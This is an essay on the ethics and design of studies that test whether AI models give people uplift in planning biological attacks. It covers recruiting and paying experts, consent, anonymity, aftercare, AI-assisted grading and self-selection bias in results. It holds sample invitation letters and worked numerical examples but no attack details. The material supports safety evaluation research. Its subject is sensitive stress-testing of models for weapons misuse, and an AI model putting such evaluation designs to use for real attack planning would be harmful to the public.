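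Somebody outside the study should check in with participants afterwards, perhaps after a week and again after a month. Content moderators have avoided counsellors for fear that their employer would hear what they said, or that the material would traumatise the counsellor. In one survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed than those who didn't. The services may still have helped if the most distressed moderators were the most likely to use them.

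The caller can ask about changes in behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and physical health, which photographers watch for in themselves. Participants can answer without describing a plan, so the caller need not handle secret material. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring workers' wellbeing can turn into surveillance or create a legal liability. The caller should therefore keep no notes that the sponsor can see, and should report only problems with the study itself, such as sessions that run too long. The organiser will learn less about individual participants, but participants are more likely to answer honestly.

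### Credit, anonymity and a choice made later

Organisers must also decide whose names to publish. Hong and colleagues name their ten advisers but thank the participants only as a group. This is sensible because the advisers helped shape the study and approved its publication, while the participants had no say in either.

Named credit gives an expert something to show a promotion committee, but readers may take the name as approval of the whole report, including conclusions the expert never saw. The credit is also permanent, so an expert can't remove it after changing jobs. A precise credit, such as "Graded plans for technical accuracy and did not review the conclusions", helps a little because it is clearer than a name in a list of thanks. According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies sometimes reward outside experts with prestige instead of money, but prestige is worthless to someone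 who needs to stay anonymous.

Anonymity protects people from strangers better than from colleagues. The Amazon study had 11 or 12 technical experts for each type of weapon, and in a small specialism a colleague might be able to guess who took part from a description of their qualifications. Active Site gave participants names such as "Wise Wolf" so that the people assessing their work would not know which group they belonged to, but participants could still see one another in the laboratory. Like a strict confidentiality agreement, anonymity also prevents participants from receiving public credit or answering criticism in public.

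A third possibility is to keep everyone anonymous until the report is almost finished, then let each person read it and decide whether to be named. This is the best default because participants can see what their names would appear beside. But if eleven of twelve graders agree to be named, colleagues may identify the twelfth or assume that this person disagreed with the findings. The organiser can avoid this by never publishing the number of graders in each specialism and by offering private confirmation of participation to those who decline. Until participants decide, someone other than the sponsor should keep the list of names, because the sponsor might press people to lend their reputations.

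Participants also need something to show an employer, whether or not their names appear. A letter like this one, for an invented grader, would be enough for most purposes:

> Dr Lind is helping the Harbour Institute study whether AI models could enable people to cause serious harm. Developers can use the results to correct a model before they release it. Dr Lind grades attack plans that other people wrote for the study. The work involves no experiments or dangerous materials. An independent ethics board approved it, and an AI company is paying for it. Dr Lind does not decide whether the company releases its model, and may disagree with our conclusions. Dr Lind may confirm everything in this letter but may not describe the plans. Please send any questions to the chair of the ethics board.

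The letter uses the phrase "attack plans" because a supervisor who later learns what a vaguer phrase meant may suspect that the expert had something to hide. A planner's letter should state just as plainly that the person writes such plans. Experts should receive a draft before they accept, so that they can show it to a supervisor or security officer while it is still easy to refuse. Naming the company would make the letter more convincing, but some studies conceal the name. Amazon's planners knew the model only as "FarSite", so they could not identify its developer. In such a study, the organiser could send a fuller letter after the work ends, but should still tell participants who is paying before they agree.

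### Handing the work to AI systems

Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could grade plans first and human experts could then check the scores. They propose this to save money and allow larger studies, but it would also spare experts a great deal of reading. They warn that the AI might be systematically biased, so the organiser would have to calibrate its scores carefully against fully human ones. Experts would therefore still need to grade a substantial set of plans without AI help.

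Each hour of the remaining work could be worse. Pendse and colleagues fear that as automated testing spreads, people will be left with the most extreme material. In a grading study, this would happen if the AI dismissed the hopeless plans and passed only the frightening ones to experts. An organiser can reduce the problem by also giving experts a random sample of the plans the AI scored low. These give the graders some relief and help show whether the AI is missing dangerous plans. Graders should enter their own score before they see the AI's, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

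Using AI to write the plans would spare people from adopting a persona and from the guilt of having written something dangerous. But such a study could not measure uplift, which depends on how well people use the models. METR notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better at completing Active Site's core tasks than novices without them. Some of the AI group barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Current models may be much easier to use well, but a study without human participants could not test this.

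AI-written plans are more useful for deciding whether a study with people is necessary. If experts find that the plans a model writes without human help are poor, the organiser still can't rule out that a skilled user would get better ones from it. If the plans are good, the developer may have enough reason to strengthen the safeguards without asking anyone to spend weeks playing the role of an attacker.

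Having an AI system write the plans does not remove complicity, because somebody still has to request them, store them and decide what to do about them. An AI system can also produce far more plans than a group of volunteers, so an expert who worries about leaks may prefer a study with fifty clumsy plans by students to one with five thousand by a strong model. Experts who object to the sponsor also have no reason to feel better, because with fewer graders, each one's judgement carries more weight in the release decision.

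### One study before and after redesign

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help people without specialist training to plan a biological attack. In the original design, twelve microbiologists each write a complete plan, six with the model and six without, working one eight-hour day a week for five weeks. The organiser then realises that the company asked about non-specialists, and redesigns the study.

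| | Before | After | Cost to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 12 microbiologists write whole plans | 144 non-specialists write one of four stages each, in a three-hour session | Cannot show whether anyone could complete a plan |
| Persona | One-page life history, first person | List of limits on money, skill and time, third person | Harder to compare with earlier studies |
| Microbiologists' job | Planning for 40 hours | Grading for 6 hours, in 90-minute sessions | No evidence about help to experts |
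| Company | Weekly call from the organiser | Planners have a support worker in the room, and graders a weekly call with one another | Staff time, and some risk that people share information |
| Aftercare | Telephone number for the company's counsellor | Paid debriefing, then two calls from someone outside the study | Fees, and less information about individuals |
| Secrecy and credit | May not say that they took part | Letter for employers, and a choice about credit at the end | Sponsor has less control over publicity |

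Two microbiologists grade each stage, so each of the twelve microbiologists reads 24 short answers, which take about 15 minutes each. On the rating sheet for comparing how distressing different designs are likely to be, the microbiologists' total falls from 11 out of 12 to 3, the same as the non-specialists' total.

The redesign slightly increases the total time that people spend on attack plans, from 480 hours to 504. Microbiologists did all the work in the original version, but in the new one they do 72 hours and non-specialists do the other 432. The new version spreads the work across many more people, none of whom spends long on it. Each of the 144 non-specialists needs the same warnings and freedom to refuse as the microbiologists.

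The company cannot use these results to judge whether the model would help a specialist. If it later wants to know that, the organiser would have to ask a few microbiologists to plan after all, but could still leave out the persona, shorten the days and give them the letter.

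## Inviting and paying experts without undue pressure

Organisers may be tempted to pressure experts to take part, because suitable experts are scarce and organisers usually believe in their studies. No published study found so far compares how weapons experts respond to different invitations or fees. The available evidence comes from studies of students, patients and members of the public, and most of the arguments come from the ethics of medical research.

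### Whom to approach

In his 1969 essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, the philosopher Hans Jonas considered whom researchers should ask first to take part. *Beyond voluntary consent* (Fethe, 1993) explains that Jonas saw no duty to volunteer for medical experiments except in a widespread emergency. He wanted researchers to give priority to volunteers who could identify with the project and felt committed to its goals. Jonas would have started with the researchers themselves, then moved on to people who understood the work less well or were less free to refuse.

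An organiser who followed Jonas would first ask whether the people who designed the study could do the work, then approach biosecurity specialists who already think such testing worthwhile. A virologist who has never thought about AI would come much later. This order also spares the people whose reputations could suffer most.

Jonas's order is harder to apply inside an AI company. The safety staff understand the purpose best, but they depend on the company for their salaries and may not feel able to refuse. An outside specialist is a better choice than a junior employee, even if the employee is more eager. Fethe also objects that identifying with a project may weaken a volunteer's consent. An enthusiast may skim the warnings because the cause seems good, so the organiser should explain the burdens to enthusiasts as carefully as to doubters.

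Who sends the invitation also matters. A doctoral student invited by her supervisor has to wonder how refusing will affect her next reference, and a scientist invited by a funder has to think about the next grant. Telling them they are free to decline doesn't help much, because they can't be sure it is true. Supervisors and funders can circulate a general notice, provided that replies go to someone else and the supervisor or funder never learns who responded.

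Hong and colleagues recruited their novices partly through advertisements at universities and on social media, which people can ignore without anyone noticing. An organiser who needs one of a few dozen specialists has to write to them personally, and the specialists know that the organiser will notice if they don't reply. The organiser can relieve some of this pressure by telling them how many people received the same letter and how many the study needs. Paying a recruiter for each person who says yes would add to the pressure.

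### Whether a specialist has a duty to take part

Some philosophers think people need a good reason to refuse to take part in medical research. In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer base this view on the idea of a public good, such as clean air or published medical knowledge. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is impractical to keep anyone from using it. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they benefit whether they contribute or not. Schaefer and colleagues conclude that everyone who benefits from medical research should take part in their fair share of it.

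They reject the simpler argument that anyone who can prevent something bad must do so. They find it unreasonably demanding, because people would have to accept serious risks whenever the benefit to society was large enough. An organiser who tells a virologist that lives depend on the study is making this argument, and if the possible harm is a pandemic, it could justify asking almost anything of anyone.

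The public-goods argument is hard to apply to attack-planning studies. Schaefer and colleagues say that an unpublished result is not a public good, and an AI company may leave most of what it learns unpublished. But they also accept that private companies can help to provide public goods, such as national defence. Like national defence, protection from biological attack benefits everyone, so a secret study could contribute to it if the company acted on the findings. An organiser who appeals to duty should therefore be able to tell the expert what the company would change after a bad result.

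The scarcity of specialists can count both for and against their having a duty to take part. Schaefer and colleagues accept that the duty to take part in research falls more heavily on sick people, because many studies need patients with a particular condition. They compare these patients to a witness to a crime, who has to testify when other people don't. By the same reasoning, a virologist with rare knowledge may have a duty that most scientists lack. But they also compare research participants to academics who review papers for journals and need not accept every request. If several AI companies keep asking the same dozen virologists, each virologist will soon have done a fair share.

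People are also excused from the duty when taking part is excessively burdensome or would violate a sincere religious belief about the body. A settled conviction against designing weapons, even on paper, seems to deserve similar respect. Schaefer and colleagues argue that giving to charity doesn't fulfill the duty, because charity is a separate sphere. That argument applies less well to a virologist who already spends her career preventing biological attacks.

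Jonas's exception for emergencies adds little to the organiser's case. In an essay that the President's Council on Bioethics discussed at its *Sixth Meeting* (2002), Jonas distinguished averting a disaster from promoting a good. A routine attack-planning study before a model's release measures a danger without removing it, and no attack is in progress, although the study may sound like an attempt to avert a disaster. The exception would apply more naturally if investigators had found someone using a model to make a weapon and urgently needed a virologist to interpret the transcripts.

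Jonas thinks the organiser must justify asking, whereas Schaefer and colleagues think the expert must justify refusing. However, Schaefer and colleagues still insist on informed consent and oppose any penalty for withdrawing. An organiser also cannot find out whether an expert's reasons are good enough without interrogating the expert, so in practice both views support letting experts refuse without explanation.

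### Giving reasons and applying pressure

Organisers may give experts reasons to take part, which the experts can check, weigh and reject. Organisers put pressure on experts when they make them worse off or embarrassed for refusing, or leave them too little time to think.

"Lives depend on this" gives an expert a reason to take part when the organiser supplies the missing facts: "The company has agreed to strengthen its safeguards if the model helps people substantially. Without you, we will have eleven graders instead of twelve." This is less stirring, but it lets the expert judge how much difference taking part would make. The organiser should also leave out "someone worse will do it", the argument George's older colleague used, unless the facts support it.

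Appeals to duty are acceptable if the organiser presents them as an argument that thoughtful people disagree with. They become pressure when the organiser repeats them after a refusal or implies that only a selfish person would say no.

Pressure that builds gradually is harder to notice. An expert might agree to comment on a study's design, then to grade a few plans, then to explain why one fails, and finally to write a better one. Each request is slightly larger than the last, so no single step seems the right place to stop. Experts who want to stop may carry on anyway, as some participants did in Slater's experiment with the virtual woman.

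Starting with a mild task can be considerate if experts know from the start what the most disturbing task will be. It lets them find out how the work feels. The organiser should describe the most disturbing task in the invitation and have someone other than the session leader ask for consent again before each change of task.

The reverse sequence also puts pressure on experts. If an organiser asks for a complete plan and offers grading only after the expert refuses, the expert may agree to grade because a second refusal feels rude. An organiser willing to offer either job should list both in the first letter.

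### Why the organiser cannot hide the purpose

Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of a harmless experiment and explain it afterwards. They can defend this if most volunteers would not have minded knowing. In an attack-planning study, many people would mind the purpose. Someone who thinks she is writing about laboratory supply chains, and learns only afterwards that her text is part of an attack plan, can no longer refuse, take back her contribution or forget what she worked out. David Dobson, of the Nth Country Experiment, learned his task only after accepting the job, when refusing might have been harder.

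Some details have to stay secret. The organiser can decide which by asking whether knowing a detail might change a reasonable expert's decision whether to take part. The type of weapon, the job, any persona, the sponsor and the plans for storing the material could all affect that decision, so experts need to know them before they agree. The name of a pathogen may matter to a few people, such as a virologist whose colleagues study it. The exact scenario and the version of the model usually matter less.

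If an important fact is too sensitive for an email, the organiser can disclose it in a secure conversation. The expert may have to sign a short confidentiality agreement first, but should still be free to decline the study afterwards. The agreement should cover the sensitive details but let the expert mention the invitation.

An organiser can withhold a fact and still be honest, as long as they admit to withholding it. They can truthfully tell experts "We can't name the pathogens until we speak", but calling the project "a study of scientific writing" is a lie, even if the participants will do a lot of writing. Likewise, participants in a randomised study need not know in advance whether they will have the AI model, but they should know that they will be assigned at random.

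### How OpenAI screened its participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives one of the more detailed published accounts of screening and consent in a biological uplift study. The company tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use the model as well as the internet. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

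OpenAI took five precautions with participants. Every participant was a US citizen or permanent resident, passed a criminal background check, received training, signed a confidentiality agreement, and gave informed consent through Gryphon's ethics board. The first four mainly protect the public from a careless or malicious participant, while the consent process mainly protects the participants.

The training was still useful to the experts. Gryphon explained dual-use research, weighed its benefits against the potential for misuse, and stressed that what participants produced could help an adversary carry out an attack, even if it came from public sources. An expert worried about complicity needs to hear this before agreeing. Gryphon rightly gave the training alongside the consent process, but an expert who has already travelled to a secure site may feel awkward about leaving. An organiser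 can avoid this by holding the training remotely a few days earlier.

OpenAI also took care to limit what participants learned. Each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a weapon. The company limited the number of participants partly to expose fewer people to dangerous information. The biologists worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median biologist finished in about three.

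The published account leaves out much of what a reluctant expert would want to know. OpenAI asked participants how difficult they found the tasks but does not report whether the work distressed them. It also does not discuss harm to their reputations or what happened to the answers of anyone who withdrew. Participants were trained not to discuss the study's content, but the account does not make clear whether they could tell an employer they had taken part. OpenAI mentions payment as one of the large costs but gives no amount. Gryphon may have handled all of this well in unpublished consent forms.

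Gryphon wrote the tasks, trained the participants, graded the answers and supplied the ethics board. Many universities also review their own research, but an expert with doubts about a study might have more trust in an outside board, like the one Hong and colleagues used.

### What to pay

Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, distinguish three reasons for paying research participants. Reimbursement covers costs such as travel, compensation is for time and inconvenience, and an incentive is anything beyond these that an organiser offers purely to persuade people to take part. They cite a survey of 610 American research ethics professionals, in which 97% thought it acceptable to reimburse healthy volunteers, but only 58% thought it acceptable to motivate them with an incentive.

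Experiments give less support than one might expect to the usual worry about incentives, which is that an offer can be attractive enough to make people misjudge or ignore the risks of taking part. This effect is known as undue inducement.

In *Informative inducement* (2010), Cryder, London and colleagues measured people's interest in potentially risky studies that offered different payments. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them think the studies were riskier and spend longer reading about the risks. People seemed to assume that researchers would pay a lot only for something dangerous. This effect grew when the researchers said that payment was linked to risk. According to Relias Media's *High pay*, Cryder advises ethics boards to make sure participants know whether the payment reflects risk. An expert might likewise read a surprisingly large fee as a sign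 that the work is horrible or that others have refused it.

Payment sometimes reflects risk. *When money talks* cites a survey in which about a third of research institutes said they considered anticipated risk when setting pay. But it notes that studies disagree about whether people treat payment as a sign of risk.

Halpern and colleagues tested incentives on patients deciding whether to join two real trials (*Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, 2021). One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a scheme to get hospital patients walking.

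| Trial | No incentive | Smaller incentive | Larger incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 21.8% agreed | 35.9% agreed ($200) | 47.1% agreed ($500) |
| Walking | 45.4% agreed | 48.1% agreed ($100) | 43.0% agreed ($300) |

Money more than doubled the proportion of patients who agreed to take part in one trial and made no clear difference in the other. Patients also rated the trial's risks on a ten-point scale. If money had made them disregard the risks, larger payments should have weakened the link between seeing more risk and refusing. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence of this in either trial. Unlike Cryder's participants, the patients did not spend significantly more time on the risk information when offered more money.

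These results are reassuring about physical risk in fairly safe trials. They are much weaker evidence about the burden someone feels after writing an attack plan, because nobody asked the patients to do anything they might think wrong.

*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) comes closer to the problem by testing payments for something that many found revolting. Ambuehl offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects. Before deciding, most chose to watch either a video about reasons to eat insects or one about reasons not to. The higher offer raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81% to 89%.

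After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then name the lowest payment they would accept. Ambuehl counted a decision as a mistake if someone had agreed to eat an insect but now wanted more than the offer. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30, partly because $30 compensates for more disgust than $3 does. When he removed any effect of the offer on the prices people named, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains. Even then, he found no case for allowing the $3 offer and banning the $30 one.

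A second experiment offered 58 German students between €20 and €80 to accept a 50% risk of losing €100. They first chose one of two computerised advisers. The Bold Adviser always recommended the gamble when it would succeed, but also did so half the time when it would fail. A favourable recommendation from this adviser therefore raised the chance of success only to two-thirds:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

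When the payment was at least €70, students chose the Bold Adviser 47% of the time, compared with 30% when it was €30 or less. They also became too optimistic, putting the average chance of success at 57% when it was 50%. But costly mistakes were only slightly more common at the higher payments.

Ambuehl shows that a perfectly rational person would also look for more encouragement when the payment is higher, because they would lose more by missing a good offer. He concludes that biased searching does not prove that money harms people. But he did not test for effects on their autonomy or the quality of their consent, which matter a great deal when the burden is moral.

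An organiser can easily correct for biased searching by giving every expert the arguments on both sides. The letter that makes the offer should also include the case against taking part, so that experts don't have to look for it. This is especially important if the fee is high, since Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) found in *Who Opts In* that higher pay disproportionately attracts people who find it harder to learn about an offer.

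Money may also tempt people to hide relevant information. *The influence of risk and monetary payment on the research participation decision* found that higher payments did not make people overlook the risks of hypothetical studies, but somewhat influenced whether they would conceal activities that the study's rules restricted. A scientist who wants the fee might not mention that her employer forbids outside work, or that a previous study gave her nightmares. The organiser can ask about such things before mentioning any amount.

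The timing of payment can create pressure even when the total is modest. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. They told participants that anyone who withdrew would keep their pay for time already spent, but a bonus still makes it expensive to leave near the end. Suppose a planner earns $150 an hour for 40 hours, plus $2,000 for finishing. If she left with four hours to go, she would give up $2,600, so she is effectively earning $650 an hour to continue. Putting the whole budget into the hourly rate is fairer.

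### Whether money can make up for a moral cost

Whether extra pay is fair depends on why an expert dislikes the work. A chemist who thinks simulating an attack plan is justified but disgusting can reasonably ask for more money, as people do for other unpleasant jobs. But if a chemist thinks the work is wrong, doubling her fee gives her no reason to change her mind, and if she accepts, she may later feel that the company paid her to act against her conscience.

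Challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, raise a similar question about danger. *Payment in challenge studies* compared the views of 264 members of the public with those of 36 experts on such studies. It found that 92% of the public respondents agreed that pay should reflect risk and that anyone harmed should receive more, compared with 28% of the experts. But 72% of the public respondents also agreed that large payments could impair judgement, so many evidently think extra pay is both fair and somewhat risky.

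*Compensation for cures* argues, as part of its case for paying challenge volunteers a premium, that ethics boards are no better than informed volunteers at judging how much money is too much. This argument has some force for scientists with doctorates, who can understand a study's risks at least as well as a board can. It is weaker for moral burdens, which may become clear only later. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins understood their software very well but began to worry only after they saw its list of molecules.

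Al and colleagues object to large incentives for a different reason. Even people who see the risks clearly may take part against their wishes if they need the money badly enough. Without better evidence, they suggest limiting incentives to €100. This limit does not apply to compensation, so an organiser who accepted it could still pay a virologist a normal consulting rate for forty hours' work. A postdoctoral researcher on a short contract is more likely than a professor to feel unable to refuse that fee.

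An organiser rarely knows which kind of reluctance an expert feels, and asking may seem intrusive. The organiser can pay the same hourly rate for planning and grading, based on what such experts normally earn, so that nobody loses money by choosing the job they find less troubling. Planners can have extra paid breaks instead of a higher rate. The organiser should never raise the offer to someone who has refused on moral grounds, because this treats an objection as a bargaining position. If several people say that the rate is too low, the organiser can raise it for everyone.

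Participants should also be free to refuse the money. Some may want to be able to say they took part without pay, particularly if they have doubts about the sponsor.

### A model invitation

The invented Harbour Institute could use the following letter to recruit microbiologists as graders.

> Dear Dr Osei, we are studying whether an AI model could help people without specialist training to plan a biological attack. We are writing to 40 microbiologists and need 12. You would grade short sections of attack plans that other people have written, but would not write or correct any. The work takes six hours, in four sessions over two weeks. Some people find this reading upsetting, at the time or later. The company that makes the model is paying us. It has agreed in writing to strengthen its safeguards if the model gives substantial help, but has not agreed to publish the results. Some scientists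 think that nobody should write such plans, or that studies like this make AI companies look more responsible than they are. You may agree with them. Before you decide, we will name the company and the pathogens on a secure call, and ask you to keep the pathogens and the plans confidential. You may tell anyone that we invited you and, if you take part, that you graded plans. We pay $150 an hour for eight hours, including training and a debriefing. The fee is for your time and does not reflect any physical danger. You may refuse it. You may stop at any time without giving a reason, and we will pay you for the hours you have worked. Until 14 days after your last session, you may also ask us to delete your scores. After that we will have combined them with other people's and cannot remove them. You can decline by replying "no" or ignoring this letter. We will send one reminder if we do not hear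 from you, and nothing more if you say no. We will not tell your employer or the company that you declined. Dr Marsh, who does not work for us or the company, can answer questions in confidence.

The invitation letter uses the word "attack" in its first sentence so that a reader who objects to the whole idea knows immediately what the work involves. The letter contains nothing that would help an attacker, since any recipient may forward it.

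The criticisms in the third paragraph may deter some experts. But if an expert would have withdrawn after hearing them from a colleague, declining at the start is better for both the expert and the study. The promise about safeguards is there because many experts will want to know what their work could change. If the company has made no such promise, the institute should say so.

Silence counts as a refusal, so people don't have to write an excuse. The single reminder is for those who missed the letter. If an expert declines on the secure call, the organiser should only thank them, but may answer any factual question they ask. The institute must also keep its promise not to pass on names, so it should store the invitation list where neither the company nor the graders' employers can see it.

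A planner needs a different paragraph about withdrawal, because deleting a score is much easier than undoing a plan. It could read:

> You may stop at any time. If you ask within 14 days of your last session, we will destroy everything you wrote, every copy of your conversations with the model, and any scores. If you ask later, we will still destroy the text and conversations but will keep the scores. We cannot erase what you or the graders remember of the plan.

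The institute can make this promise only if it controls all the copies. OpenAI saved its participants' queries to the model for later analysis, and another developer might do the same, so the institute's contract with the developer has to require deletion on request. The institute also has to check its backups and the graders' computers for copies.

Withdrawals can distort the results. Zhang and colleagues found that testers could feel worse about work they had done well, so the planners most likely to want their plans destroyed may be those who wrote the most workable ones. Deleting their scores would then make the model look safer than it is. The organiser can ask a planner who withdraws whether the institute may keep the score after destroying the text. If the planner wants the score removed too, perhaps because they object to the sponsor, the organiser should agree as long as the deadline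 has not passed. The organiser should also report how many people withdrew their work.

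## Checking who agreed and how that affects the results

When the invented Harbour Institute tells 40 microbiologists that its study involves attack plans, most of those who find the idea repugnant or worry about what a supervisor would think will decline. Those who accept may write or grade plans differently from those who declined, in which case the results will represent the volunteers better than the profession. Researchers call this difference between volunteers and everyone eligible self-selection. An organiser can't avoid it by hiding the study's purpose, but can estimate how much it affects the results.

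### A rule for who takes part

A simple rule describes the choice. A person accepts when:

pay + sense of purpose > time cost + moral cost + reputational cost

Suppose two microbiologists are each offered $1,200 for eight hours of grading. Both value the feeling of doing something useful at $300 and their time at $900, so each would accept moral and reputational burdens worth up to $600. Dr Ames has a moral burden of $100 and a reputational burden of $200, and accepts. Dr Brandt has the same reputational burden but a moral burden of $500, for a total of $700, so she declines. She would accept a fee of $1,350.

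The fee therefore affects what kind of people take part as well as how many. Two studies that ask for identical work but pay differently may recruit groups with different attitudes, so anyone comparing their results should check for this. Some people would refuse any fee, and the rule can account for them only if their moral burden is treated as infinite.

Experts may agree to take part even if they are uneasy about the work. Dr Brandt would still accept a moral cost of $1,000 if she valued the study's purpose at $1,500. The volunteers may therefore include some deeply troubled experts, who will tend to be unusually committed to the study's aims.

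The rule is useful only if the organiser asks people about their sense of purpose and the moral burden they feel, rather than inferring these from their decisions. In *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank illustrates the problem with a man who drinks used engine oil and dies in agony. An economist who can invent any taste to explain any choice will conclude that the man must have liked the oil. An organiser who infers motives from decisions could likewise explain every acceptance by a strong sense of purpose and every refusal by a heavy moral burden.

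Evidence from ordinary jobs supports the idea that pay can offset some moral burdens. Students about to graduate from Cornell University told Frank that they would want considerably more money to write advertisements for a cigarette brand than for a cancer charity. Their choices were hypothetical, but wage records also show that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more than comparable work. Such work attracts those who care least about acting morally. This may not be true of weapons experts, many of whom would take part out of duty rather than indifference because they think the study protects people.

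The wording of an advertisement can change who volunteers. In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland recruited students with two newspaper advertisements based on the one for the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners and some of the guards became cruel. One asked for volunteers for a psychological study "of prison life", and the other left those words out. Students who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance and readiness to manipulate others, and lower on empathy and altruism. Carnahan and McFarland suggested that the original experiment might have attracted similar people, which could help explain the cruelty.

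Craig Haney and Philip Zimbardo, who had run the original experiment, rejected this explanation. They replied that they had screened their volunteers, whose personality scores were in the normal range, and had chosen the guards at random. Carnahan and McFarland also never put their own volunteers in a mock prison, so they could not show that these students would have behaved worse there. The reply weakens Carnahan and McFarland's explanation of the cruelty, but not their finding about recruitment.

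The words "attack plans" in an invitation may similarly affect who answers it, but nobody seems to have tested this. The phrase could attract both people who enjoy the subject and people who feel a duty to prevent attacks, and an organiser would want to know the proportion of each.

### How far the results can shift

Self-selection distorts a result only if the people who are more likely to accept also differ in the thing the study measures. Statisticians express the error, or bias, like this:

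bias = covariance of acceptance probability and outcome ÷ mean acceptance probability

The bias is the gap between the average in the sample and the average among everyone eligible. The covariance between acceptance and the outcome is positive if people with higher outcomes are more likely to accept, and negative if they are less likely to. If acceptance is unrelated to the outcome, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however many people decline.

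In a hypothetical study, experts write attack plans with or without a model, and graders score the plans from 0 to 10. Uplift is the number of points the model adds. Of the eligible experts, 60% are comfortable with the task and 40% are uneasy.

| | At ease | Uneasy | All experts | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all experts | 60% | 40% | 100% | |
| Chance of accepting | 30% | 5% | 20% | |
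| Share of the sample | 90% | 10% | | 100% |
| Average score without the model | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Uplift | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Average score with the model | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.04 | 5.86 |

For the score without the model, the covariance is the average of acceptance times score, minus the product of their averages:

(0.6 × 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 6) − (0.2 × 5.4) = 1.02 − 1.08 = −0.06

Dividing by the mean acceptance of 0.2 gives a bias of −0.3, which is 5.1 minus 5.4. The same steps for uplift give a covariance of 0.024 and a bias of 0.12.

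This sample makes the model look more helpful than it would be to experts as a whole, but makes the finished plans look less dangerous. If the developer had promised to strengthen its safeguards at an uplift of 0.7, the uplift in this sample would trigger that promise, but the average uplift for all experts would not.

The figures are based on the assumption that uneasy experts know more, perhaps because they have longer careers and have thought harder about consequences, and gain less from a model. The opposite is just as plausible, since uneasy experts might be biologists who have never worked on weapons, who would score lower alone and gain more from a model. A sample without them would then understate the uplift, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

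To reduce the error, the organiser has to make the study more acceptable to uneasy people in particular, perhaps by letting them explain the work to an employer. If this raised their acceptance from 5% to 15%, the sample would show a score of 5.25 and an uplift of 0.70. Inviting ten times as many people would only produce ten times as many participants with the same mix of attitudes. Doubling the acceptance rate in both groups would double both the covariance and the mean, so the error would stay the same.

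### Why random assignment does not remove the error

Organisers of uplift studies often rely on random assignment, which prevents many other errors but can't correct for who agreed to take part, because it happens afterwards. In the invented study, both the group with the model and the group without it would have roughly nine at-ease experts for every uneasy one. The difference between the groups would fairly measure the model's effect on that mix of people, but not on experts in general.

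If the model helped everyone equally, this would not affect the uplift estimate, because the average scores would be 0.3 too low in both groups and the difference between them would still be correct. But if reluctance is correlated with how much a person gains from the model, random assignment does not give the right uplift for experts as a whole.

The organiser could correct the result by giving uneasy participants extra weight, to match their 40% share of all experts. In theory this recovers the true uplift of 0.64, but 100 invitations would yield about 20 participants, only two of them uneasy. If the organiser splits the 20 at random into groups of ten, there is a 47% chance that both uneasy people end up in the same group, leaving nobody to compare them with. Even if they are separated, 40% of each group's result will depend on one person's plan.

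An organiser who asks participants about their unease before assigning them to groups can divide the uneasy ones evenly. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with AI experience, trying to give each of their three groups the same proportion of people at each level of experience. Unease would be as easy to record, as long as participants know the sponsor will not see their answers.

People can also drop out after being assigned to a group. If a model's answers disturb some planners so much that they leave, the group with the model will end up with fewer uneasy members than the group without it. The organiser should therefore report departures separately for each group.

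### Participants who agree but hold back

Some reluctant people accept and then do less than they could. A planner might leave a plan vague on purpose, or stop questioning a model when its answers become alarming. This adds a separate error, because the study then measures willingness to do the task as well as ability.

If the uneasy participants in the invented study held back equally with and without the model, their scores would fall but the uplift would stay the same. If they instead held back only when they had the model, and lost a full point, their measured uplift would be −0.6 instead of 0.4, and the uplift measured across the whole sample would be 0.66. That is close to the true figure of 0.64, but only because two errors happen to cancel.

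Pressing uneasy experts to take part could then make the result less accurate. If 15% of them accepted, they would form a quarter of the sample, and the same behaviour would lower the measured uplift to 0.45.

The RAND team that contested its scenario may be an example, though its complaint may not have been moral. Mouton and colleagues report that this team also seemed to do relatively badly, and tentatively suggest that the two might be related. The team had no AI model, so a weak plan from it would have made the models look better. Across all four scenarios, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. Leaving out the disputed scenario widens this gap to about 0.57 points, though part of the change comes from also leaving out two model-assisted plans, one of them among the better ones. Still, with only four main teams in the comparison group, one half-hearted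 team can move the result by more than the difference the researchers were trying to measure.

Activity logs can show low effort but not the reason for it. OpenAI found that a small but significant fraction of participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. The company allowed this because a real attacker might also ignore the model. A participant might ignore GPT-4 out of habit, distrust or reluctance, and the logs would look the same in each case.

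Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, sensibly advise observers to document what participants do and avoid inferring what they think or feel. The organiser can find out about reluctance by asking participants privately at the end how hard they tried and whether they left anything out because they did not want to write it. Nobody should ask them to supply what they left out.

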